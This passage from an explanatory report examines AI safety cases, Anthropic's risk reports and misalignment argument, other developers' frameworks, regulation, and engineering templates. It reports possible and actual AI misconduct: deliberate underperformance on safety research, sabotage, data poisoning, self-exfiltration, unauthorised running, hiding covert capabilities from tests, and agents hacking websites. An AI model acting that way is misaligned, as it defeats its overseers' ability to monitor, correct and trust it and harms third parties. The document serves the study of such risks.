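Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that this literature uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They object mainly to its focus on deployment. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one part of that work. Many AI sketches, by contrast, base the claim that a model is safe to release on tests having found nothing seriously wrong. They contain little about earlier decisions, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data or to avoid a design whose reasoning people cannot follow.

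The objection is strongest against the cyber template and Clymer and colleagues' framework, both of which explicitly focus on deployment decisions. It is weaker for the period after release. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and withdrawing approval if new evidence undermines a case, and the cyber template includes procedures for revision and emergencies. Balesni and colleagues say their arguments should apply throughout a system's life, including training, and one of their supporting arguments is about the training process. However, their worked example starts with a finished agent.

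The cyber template rests its claim about novel attacks directly on evidence, and their objection to this holds because the claim is far too broad. As a general rule of notation, the objection would be too strict, since the lowest claims in any safety case rest directly on evidence. A monitoring plan could directly support the claim that monitoring takes place. To support the claim that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk, the template would also need arguments that monitoring would detect them early enough and that the developer would act. The two defeaters that Goemans and colleagues recorded are objections to these missing steps.

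The third concern is that such habits spread. Bowen and others argued in a 2025 paper that safety cases are insufficient because a developer needs to confirm only one compelling case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that evaluation continues after release. They suspect that the AI sketches caused the misunderstanding but accept that it may have come from elsewhere, so this example is weak evidence that the habits spread.

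The spread of "risk cases" is a clearer example. Clymer and colleagues recommended that independent experts write a risk case against each system, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. The International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI risks, repeated the recommendation, citing them. Feakins and colleagues point out that the original proposal was to replace safety cases with risk cases, and that British defence authorities rejected it. This history should have been part of the discussion, but it does not show that using both kinds of case together would fail. Paying outsiders to look for defeaters is close to what Rushby recommends.

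### The alternative argument

Feakins and colleagues offer their own example in GSN. Words in curly brackets are blanks, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In simplified form, the tree looks like this:

- Top goal: {frontier AI system} does not lead to {catastrophic impact} in {operational context}.
  - Strategy: argue over each hazardous event. A separate confidence argument should show that the list is complete and relevant.
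    - Goal: the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals, is sufficiently controlled.
    - Goal: the capability for hazardous CBRN output is sufficiently controlled.
      - Strategy: argue over controls throughout the system's life.
        - Development: filtering the training data reduced harmful output by X% compared with earlier models.
        - Deployment: only verified users have access to certain features.
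        - After deployment: monitoring identifies harmful output at a rate of X%.

The deceptive-alignment branch has the same three stages. This structure fixes the main omission, because a developer who did nothing during training would have an obvious gap in the tree. It also keeps doubts about the list of hazards in a separate confidence argument, as Hawkins recommends.

It is still a template, and many of its results are given only as "X%". The tree does not define "sufficiently controlled". If a developer filled in a 90% reduction in harmful output, a reader would still need to know how much remains, how dangerous it is and why that level is acceptable. The example contains no argument linking such a reduction to sufficient control, so it has a version of the fault that its authors criticise in the cyber template.

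Published research could fill some of the blanks. Feakins and colleagues mention a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Other parts are further from completion. Feakins and colleagues list debate among the techniques that could make a model's stated reasoning more faithful to its real reasoning, but the debate sketch they cite calls for much better techniques.

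### What the sketch authors had already said

The sketches stated many of their limitations before the critique appeared. Buhl, Sett and colleagues did not claim that a case like theirs would be "sufficient or sound". Goemans and colleagues called their template a proof of concept and ended with five open questions. Besides the one about the scale of attacks, they asked how to design better tests for each risk model, how to handle defeaters systematically, how to express degrees of confidence instead of treating claims as simply true or false, and how to know that an analysis is complete.

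UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* explains that its researchers started early to be better prepared when developers needed full safety cases. They did not expect sketches written in 2024 to give high confidence, but wanted to map the uncertainties and learn lessons for later systems. UK AISI was also unsure how much formal structure would help, since the most important details would depend on scientific debate about experiments.

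Sketches address complaints about missing data well, but they only partly address the objections of Feakins and colleagues. A sketch can include a branch for decisions made during training even when there are no results to put in it. It can also state the missing steps between a monitoring plan and a claim about novel attacks. Sketches also have practical limits. According to Bowman, Anthropic's work on real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

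Both sides agree that frontier AI lacks the established theory and standards of older industries. A carmaker can take many of its safety requirements from ISO 26262, but no equivalent standard for frontier AI defines how much dangerous capability is acceptable or which tests are adequate. Feakins and colleagues recognise this as one of the hardest problems for AI safety cases, and it affects their own example as much as the sketches. Until someone sets such requirements, developers who use either kind of template will have to justify their thresholds as well as their results.

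## Risk reports and system cards from frontier AI developers

Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 covered models that people were already using. In announcing it, Bowman and colleagues wrote that the company had "never prepared a complete affirmative case of this kind" and that they knew of none from other frontier developers. Anthropic now publishes such reports regularly, but system cards are still more common in the industry.

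### Why Anthropic chose the name "risk report"

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules about catastrophic risks, to write an affirmative case once a model passed a certain capability threshold. The case would identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. No model had reached the threshold by October 2025, so the pilot was practice for writing the required case.

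Bowman and colleagues avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance. They argued only for the size of the risk, which they concluded was very low but not completely negligible. Showing that a system is acceptably safe also requires explaining why a risk of that size is acceptable, and the pilot did not set a standard for that. In a later talk, however, Bowman introduced the pilot as a first attempt at a misalignment safety case and said that no frontier developer had previously published anything he would describe that way.

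The pilot mainly covered Claude Opus 4. The team was moderately confident that this model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It did not think this was sufficient, so it also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one at a time. Anthropic (2025) relied largely on evidence up to 20 August, almost ten weeks before publication, and included only limited discussion of newer models. The exercise led Anthropic to revise its list of threats and change its training to make models' stated reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

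Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, made risk reports a requirement. It also withdrew the commitment behind the affirmative case, made in earlier versions, to reduce the risk from Anthropic's models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 turned that standard into a recommendation that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

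Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes some commitments that depend on what competitors do. For example, if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to get one.

### What the policy requires

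Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every model the public can use, and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

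A report has to include:

- the threats that Anthropic assessed and how it chose them
- test results and other evidence for each model
- the safeguards and how well they work
- the risk that remains, for each threat and overall
- whether the benefits justify that risk, and why
- noteworthy changes since the last report, including cases where Anthropic departed from the practices it had described

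The judgement about benefits is the closest thing to a claim of acceptable safety. It sets no fixed limit on risk, so a larger expected benefit could justify a larger risk. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors if the company believes that the industry as a whole imposes a high risk and defends its own models partly because they add little to it. If that defence is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

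The policy requires a full outside review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions prevent readers from meaningfully judging the conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this definition. The Trust can request a review at any time but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, nevertheless reviewed one part of the risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

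### The misalignment argument of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section has the most formal argument. It mainly concerns two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

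Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a fully informed, reasonable person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the values Anthropic has set for the model. Honest mistakes do not count. The section considers eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe:

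1. Models put less than full effort into safety research in general.
2. They undermine particular pieces of safety research.
3. They hide code that would help future misaligned models.
4. They poison the training data of future models.
5. They copy themselves out of Anthropic's control and operate independently.
6. They keep running inside Anthropic without authorisation.
7. They undermine research at other major AI developers.
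8. They undermine decisions within major governments.

Anthropic had used the same list in February 2026 for a report on Claude Opus 4.6. In a broader risk report that month, Anthropic organised its overall assessment by pathway, whereas the August argument starts from eight numbered claims and then applies them to the pathways.

To connect the claims, Anthropic divides the expected harm from these pathways into three parts. Known misalignment is any form that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a wide range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The expected harm is the sum of the three parts:

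Expected harm = known + unknown context-dependent + unknown pervasive

Each part is the product of three factors:

Probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that Anthropic fails to prevent

Balesni and colleagues also multiplied probabilities in their sketch about scheming, and they too used the formula mainly to organise their reasoning. Anthropic rates the factors in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". Mowshowitz calls the formulas accounting identities, meaning that they are true by definition and don't show how large the factors are. The eight claims have to establish the size of each factor.

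| Claim | Its role in the argument | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Allows Anthropic to treat a lack of observed sabotage as evidence | Models do poorly in tests of hidden reasoning and action |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Limits the harm from known misalignment, which certainly occurs | Observed misbehaviour seems to serve the assigned task, not a hidden goal |
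| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Limits its probability | Earlier models, experiments, the training process and an alignment assessment |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Limits its probability and harm together | Similar evidence to claim 3, with less confidence |
| 5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Limits the share of harm it fails to prevent | It would probably notice a problem in time to respond |
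| 6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Limits the same share for pervasive misalignment | A weaker form of the reasoning for claim 5 |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Allows Anthropic to set aside other pathways | The team's best effort to identify them |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Allows Anthropic to set aside deliberate tampering | Tampering is difficult, and few people would want a catastrophe |

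This is a connected argument, so a critic can test it in the same way as a safety case.

Claim 3 rests on four supporting claims. Anthropic concludes that unknown pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" from each of two sources, its experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment. It concludes only "somewhat unlikely" from each of the other two, experiments with deliberately misaligned models and the training process. Together, the four are meant to support "very unlikely". Separate lines of evidence can add up in this way, but only to the extent that they would not all fail for the same reason. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend on Anthropic being able to detect misalignment.

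Claim 6 has a different problem. Mowshowitz points out that if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it and is therefore unlikely to have prevented the harm. The formula's third factor applies only if the misalignment has occurred, so Anthropic has to estimate how well its safeguards would work if it were wrong about claim 3. It claims only "somewhat likely", which partly answers the objection.

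Claim 7 plays the same role as the level-crossing example's assumption that the list of hazards is complete. Mowshowitz finds the eight pathways useful but insufficient. He argues that dealing with those eight dangers would be good evidence about unlisted ones only if the eight were a fair test that Anthropic had not prepared for. He also objects that the section covers only intentional harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks most of the damage in the events around that attack was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, so an argument about deliberate sabotage would not cover much of it.

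### What follows if claim 1 fails

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. Years of use without visible sabotage are good evidence that models are not trying to commit it if they lack this ability, but much weaker evidence if they have it. Claims 2 to 6 all use this reasoning to some degree. Anthropic puts the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first in its list of limitations, and Mowshowitz reports that the company accepts many other claims would fail in that case.

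The numbers in the next table are invented. They represent harm on a scale where 100 is the worst outcome, and each cell shows the three factors multiplied in order.

| Kind of misalignment | If claim 1 is true | If claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.05 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.00 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.002 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.02 × 50 × 0.9 = 0.90 |
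| Total | 0.11 | 2.00 |

No single factor rises more than tenfold, but the total rises about eighteenfold because several factors rise together. If there is a 10% chance that claim 1 is false, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.00, or about 0.30, and two-thirds of it comes from the unlikely case. With numbers like these, the most important question in the argument is how unlikely that case is, which the report describes only in words.

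It is also hard to get evidence for claim 1 that doesn't depend on the claim being true. The evidence comes mostly from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide those capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but expects it to become less likely to be true.

Within three weeks, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reported "somewhat stronger covert capabilities" than in previous models. Anthropic considers the test results weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, but does not believe that they raise the risk above the August assessment. This single increase does not refute claim 1, which concerns strong capabilities, but it is a step in the wrong direction, and claim 1 supports most of the other claims.

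Another defeater is that Anthropic may fail to notice problems, regardless of what its models can hide. According to Mowshowitz, the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low" in its pilot report in October 2025. In April 2026, it rated the overall risk for Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" and warned that it needed to speed up its work on safeguards. It raised the rating to "low" in its August report and kept it there for Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

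Anthropic attributes the August change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. As Mowshowitz quotes the report, the arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but the company chose the higher rating out of caution. That is a sensible response to doubts that apply to the whole argument rather than to any single claim. Rushby's strict standard would require the author to state those doubts as premises, whereas Anthropic adjusted the conclusion.

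The two ratings are also inconsistent. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so it cannot be "very low". Mowshowitz makes this point and says he would be inclined to choose "medium". He adds that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium". Without definitions, an outsider cannot show that any of the three is wrong.

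The report includes facts that a company writing only to reassure people would leave out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes two of them. Anthropic handled 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, and it downgraded its own safety verdict from February. The policy's rule about reporting changes and deviations gives the company a reason to disclose such facts, and readers can judge a report better by reading the corrections in the next one. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the misalignment argument, in which Claude raised the concern, shared by Mowshowitz, that training might teach models to do well on the alignment tests themselves. Such a review can find real faults, but it can't replace an independent one because Claude is the kind of system being assessed.

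### What a system card adds

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, whereas a risk report covers all its models together. The card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Its section on alignment risk updates the claims in the August risk report instead of arguing the case again, so a reader needs both documents to follow the reasoning. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same arrangement in the November card.

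The rest of the Mythos 5.1 card is mostly results. The section on novel biological weapons comes closest to an inability argument like the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues. Anthropic claims that the model cannot replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. As evidence, it reports that biologists gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4, and that no expert has yet given any model the top score, which represents a world-leading specialist. It also lists persistent weaknesses, including poor strategic judgement and a lack of new ideas.

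Another exercise in the same section gave contrary evidence. Five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an engineered disease. The biologists were plant disease experts on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, although the experts kept a modest advantage on technical details. A safety case would list this exercise as a defeater for the claim about scarce experts, with the response that five teams are too few to overturn the claim and that defending crops is a different task from making a weapon. Anthropic calls its conclusion uncertain and kept the stronger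 biological safeguards it had used for Mythos 5.

Judgements in a system card can also determine what outsiders see later. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the automated research threshold in its policy, but Mowshowitz disagrees. METR's figure does not show who is right, because the policy sets the threshold at twice the normal rate of AI progress, which is different from making researchers twice as productive. If Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, it would count as "highly capable", and Anthropic would have to provide the public with an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on the model.

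### What other developers publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework that describes when they will release a model. These frameworks imply a top claim, but the claims differ:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 ties the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.
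- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defines "critical capability levels". The company has to show either that a model is below them or that it has reduced the resulting risk to an acceptable level.
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from particular catastrophes and asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. Meta said it would not release a model that it rated "high" risk and would stop developing one that it rated "critical".
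- xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 uses test scores. For example, a model had to lie in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty called MASK.

xAI's limit is the easiest of these for an outsider to check. It still needs an argument that a model which lies in just under half the cases poses little risk of escaping human control. A precise threshold does not make a case stronger if nothing connects it to the harm, as the 0.1% limit on false positives in SMIRK's case also showed.

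Developers that write a connected safety argument mostly keep it internal. Under OpenAI's framework, staff write separate reports on capabilities and safeguards for an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the company publishes a system card. Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" for the analysis it reviews before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, but it publishes a shorter report. Its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the model had reached none of the critical levels. The report gave a conclusion for each danger and summarized the tests, but it did not present one argument about the model as a whole.

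In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Incident reports are a good source of defeaters, including for other companies' safety arguments, though they do not add up to a safety argument themselves. OpenAI's disclosures, for example, affected Anthropic's rating.

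Outside organisations have tested models for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the companies have included findings in their publications. These tests provide evidence about a model, whereas METR's reviewers assessed whether Anthropic's reasoning in the August report supported its conclusion.

### The Model Report under the EU Code of Practice

European rules call for something closer to a safety case. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. Companies can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

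Under that chapter, a company writes a Safety and Security Model Report and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the European market, with a short extension in some circumstances. It must explain:

- how the company identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks
- why the remaining risks are acceptable, and with what margin of safety
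- which foreseeable conditions would make that justification fail
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders contributed

The Model Report has a top claim about acceptability, an argument for it and a place for defeaters. Anthropic's public risk reports have the argument and the doubts but no fixed standard of acceptability. However, each signatory defines its own acceptance criteria for its Model Report. Makers of automated vehicles have similar freedom under UL 4600.

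The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish only a summary of their reports, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signatories must revise a Model Report when its justification no longer holds.

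### Publication duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk partly by scale, as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" more loosely in its own policy and handles the legal definition in a separate compliance framework, which also covers the EU code.

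When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. A list of tests with a short conclusion could be enough, because the law does not require one connected argument. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the published conclusions some legal weight.

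Large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. They do not have to publish these summaries, so the state could receive a report on an internal model such as Model 2 that the public never sees. Anthropic discussed Model 2 publicly under its own policy.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including the duty to publish a safety framework. However, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

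## How templates are filled in, and what they help or distort

California's law and the EU code set out the topics for AI developers to cover but leave the reasoning to them. A template also supplies part of the reasoning. In the late 1990s, Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York worked out how to write templates for safety cases, starting with *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* (1997). Engineers were already reusing arguments by copying text from one project's safety case into the next. *Safety Case Patterns*, a short companion paper, lists the problems with this, including that engineers may copy an argument into a setting where its assumptions no longer hold, and that nobody can tell how far a faulty argument has spread.

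Kelly and McDermid took their remedy from software design, which had taken it from architecture. The architect Christopher Alexander described successful features of buildings together with the reasons they worked. For example, people enjoy a courtyard they can walk through that has something to look at, but have little reason to enter one with three solid walls and a single entrance. Software designers adopted the idea and gave each pattern a standard set of headings, such as its purpose and the conditions for using it. Kelly and McDermid used the same headings for safety arguments and added symbols to GSN for blanks, repeated branches and choices. They insist on the written description because a diagram alone doesn't show engineers where not to use the pattern.

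### Filling in a template step by step

The companion paper includes one fully documented pattern. It argues that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means that reducing them further would be disproportionately expensive. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

- Top goal: the developer has dealt with the system's hazards in line with ALARP.
  - Goal 1: no intolerable risks remain.
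  - Goal 2: every tolerable risk is as low as reasonably practicable. For each {Hazard X}:
    - the hazard is a necessary part of a system that brings some benefit
    - the developer has taken measures to reduce the risk
    - reducing it further would be disproportionately expensive
  - Goal 3: the risk from every other hazard is negligible.

Suppose that engineers use this pattern for the invented level crossing, where leaves on the rails could stop the detector from registering a train.

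1. Choose a template. The ALARP pattern is only for settings where people accept that principle as the way to decide when to stop reducing a risk. It also assumes that somebody has already listed the hazards.
2. Bind the blanks, which means replacing each one with something specific. The hazard log has three entries. The engineers rate the risk of a train arriving while the barriers are up as intolerable, the risk of a queue of vehicles over the track as tolerable, and the risk of the barriers rising too early as negligible.
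3. Check the stated conditions. The definitions of "intolerable", "tolerable" and "negligible" must cover every level of risk, and the hazard log must rate risks in a way that fits them. The engineers also need an agreed definition of "disproportionate".
4. Attach evidence. Trials show that treadles reduce the first risk from intolerable to tolerable. The pattern then requires the engineers to treat it like any other tolerable risk, so they add a cost comparison to show that a bridge would be disproportionately expensive.
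5. Look for defeaters. The treadles might share a power supply with the detector, so that one fault disables both. The traffic survey might have missed the harvest, when slow farm vehicles use the crossing.

The written pattern helps most with the first four steps. It describes pitfalls such as a gap between the definitions of risk, but its diagram has no place to record doubts about the evidence.

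### Templates with a place for defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) at the consultancy Adelard for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, with a transport vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind. The five main templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor that watches the system, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes after deployment. Two generic templates, for defeaters and for confidence in evidence, can strengthen any of the five.

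Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two extremes of template. With a legal template for a will, somebody else has done the thinking and the user only fills in the details, while a word-processor template supplies the standard parts of a document and leaves the thinking to the user. They wanted "scaffolding" with enough discussion for engineers to adapt it, so most of the 135-page report is explanation rather than diagrams.

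An engineer using the defeater template starts with a claim and the initial level of confidence in it. The engineer lists the reasons for doubt beneath the claim and explains how reviewers found them. The team then answers each doubt with new claims or evidence, or explains why it doesn't apply. The last step is to decide how much confidence remains. Bloomfield and colleagues call this step a calculation but expect it to often be a matter of judgement.

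In one example, a team claims that the requirements for a system with machine learning are well defined. A reviewer objects that nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of a neural network. The team can add tests linked to that requirement, or reword it to state more clearly what the network can and can't detect. Rewording it changes what the system is required to do, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the team to tell the system's future users and the people who accept the risk. They also point out that an answer may reduce a doubt without removing it.

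The report includes tables of common defeaters. These are four of those for a machine-learning sensor:

| Reason for doubt | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Trials leave out critical situations and edge cases | Recreate known incidents and analyse how the test cases are distributed |
| The data are not diverse enough | Add to the data sets |
| The trials or simulations are not realistic enough | Use several simulations with different levels of detail |
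| The performance measures do not measure safety | Justify the link between the measures and safety |

The evidence template splits "the evidence demonstrates X" into the claims that the report appears to show X and that it is trustworthy. The second claim needs its own evidence, which somebody could also question. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this could become "horribly recursive" and suggest handling trustworthiness once for the whole case where possible.

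Bloomfield and colleagues tested the approach in two workshops with experts from government and industry. Every doubt the experts raised about requirements fitted somewhere in the overall structure, which the team takes as some assurance that the structure is sound. This is weak evidence, because people who review a structure may mostly think of doubts that fit it. By February 2021, readers had responded well to the templates, but the team had not yet filled them in for a specific vehicle.

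### Evidence that templates help

*Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) comes closer to a practical test, applying a set of software safety argument patterns in case studies of a prototype driverless vehicle and an aircraft control system. The patterns divide software development into levels, from the system down to the code. At each level, engineers must show that the software meets its safety requirements, that those requirements suit the level, that the design has introduced no dangerous errors, and that the team has assessed possible failures.

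The vehicle was the Wildcat, an off-road machine from BAE Systems that normally navigated by GPS. The researchers who filled in the patterns had never used them before and had little experience with safety cases. Their existing requirement was for the vehicle to keep to its last good path if it lost the GPS signal. The patterns begin with what the software could do wrong, which this requirement didn't specify, so the researchers defined the failure as the software not planning a safe path when the signal is lost. They could then work out what each part of the software had to do to prevent it.

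The aircraft's Safety Monitor software checked critical commands against a set of safety rules. The team had planned tests at every level of the software's design, but at one level the tests would check only that the code matched the design, and nobody had shown that the design reflected the safety rules. Code that passed those tests could still have broken a rule. The patterns require evidence about safety at each level, so the team found this gap early, when it would be cheaper to fix. The developers also said that much of their usual work was general quality assurance that did not address any particular danger.

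A template can prevent omissions like these. The main fault in EUROCONTROL's safety case for the whole European airspace was that it covered each region but not the handover between regions. Another pattern by Kelly and McDermid might have prevented this. The pattern bases the claim that a system is safe on the safety of each of its functions, and it has a compulsory branch for interactions between functions.

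Hawkins and colleagues are less clear about how well the patterns suit beginners. In their conclusion, they describe the Wildcat researchers' work as relatively easy, but in their summary they mention difficulties, particularly for newcomers, and call for better teaching material. The Wildcat team also covered only one aspect of one hazard. The university that developed the patterns also evaluated them, and neither study had a comparison group, so it's unclear how many of the gaps a careful team would have found without a template.

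A shared set of patterns should also give authors and reviewers a common vocabulary. *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue* describes 45 patterns that engineers can use directly in a web-based tool. The catalogue's developers tried some of them by restructuring an existing assurance case for medical devices.

### Medical-device templates

A template for one kind of product can be much more specific. Wassyng, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, propose an almost complete assurance case for each type of device. One template would cover infusion pumps, which deliver fluids such as medicines into the body, and another would cover radiation machines. A committee of manufacturers, academics and regulators would write the argument in advance and specify what evidence each claim needs and the standard the evidence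 must meet. The manufacturer would add the details and could modify some parts.

Wassyng and colleagues expect regulators to benefit most from a public template. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews thousands of submissions a year, and its staff can't easily learn to recognise flaws if every case has a different structure. The template would also give manufacturers an example to study. These benefits are plausible, but Wassyng and colleagues did not measure them, and they say much work remains to show whether the idea is practical.

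The proposed template starts from the top claim that the device does what its designers intended, with a tolerable risk of harm, rather than from a list of hazards. The reason given is that people find ways around a device that doesn't meet their needs. In one secondhand example, staff removed a protective cone from a radiation machine because they could not otherwise treat obese patients. Engineers working through a standard list of hazards could easily miss this danger.

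Wassyng and colleagues also want every template to include the reasoning that is missing from many industrial cases. They criticise an example in the GSN standard that splits a claim into two smaller ones without explaining why the larger claim follows from them. A box labelled "strategy" only repeats what the arrows show. They add a separate box for the reasoning, so that a manufacturer who changes the template can check whether the reasoning still holds.

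### What happened with infusion pumps

The FDA began asking for safety cases for infusion pumps in 2010, after persistent problems with the devices. Early cases were poor, according to the headline of Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says* reports that preparing the cases was delaying applications.

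In its final guidance in 2014, the FDA encouraged pump manufacturers to reuse patterns and learn from past safety cases, but told them to check that the old material applied to the new device. It still wanted a unique safety case for every newly developed pump.

Commenters disputed the FDA's estimates of how long it takes to prepare a safety case. The FDA first estimated 56 hours, allowing one hour for each hazard in its draft guidance, and then doubled this to 112 after a complaint. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014) summarises two further comments. One commenter had developed a template for a safety case report and informally surveyed manufacturers, who reported an average of 12.83 person-months and a maximum of 36. At 160 hours a month, the average is about 2,050 hours. The other commenter estimated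 560 hours for an experienced team.

The FDA kept its figure of 112 hours, arguing that most of the effort goes into finding and dealing with hazards, which manufacturers have to do anyway. If so, a template can save only part of the total time, because it helps more with writing the argument than with testing the pump. The comments suggest that experience saves time, but they don't compare teams with and without a template.

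The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes a pilot of 30 applications with safety cases between April 2010 and August 2012. More pumps gained clearance than before, and fewer manufacturers withdrew their applications. The FDA's review times stayed about the same, but manufacturers took longer to answer its questions. During the same period, the FDA also held a public workshop and began inspecting all 20 registered manufacturers, which may account for some of the improvement. The pilot didn't test templates separately.

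### A filled-in template with uneven tests

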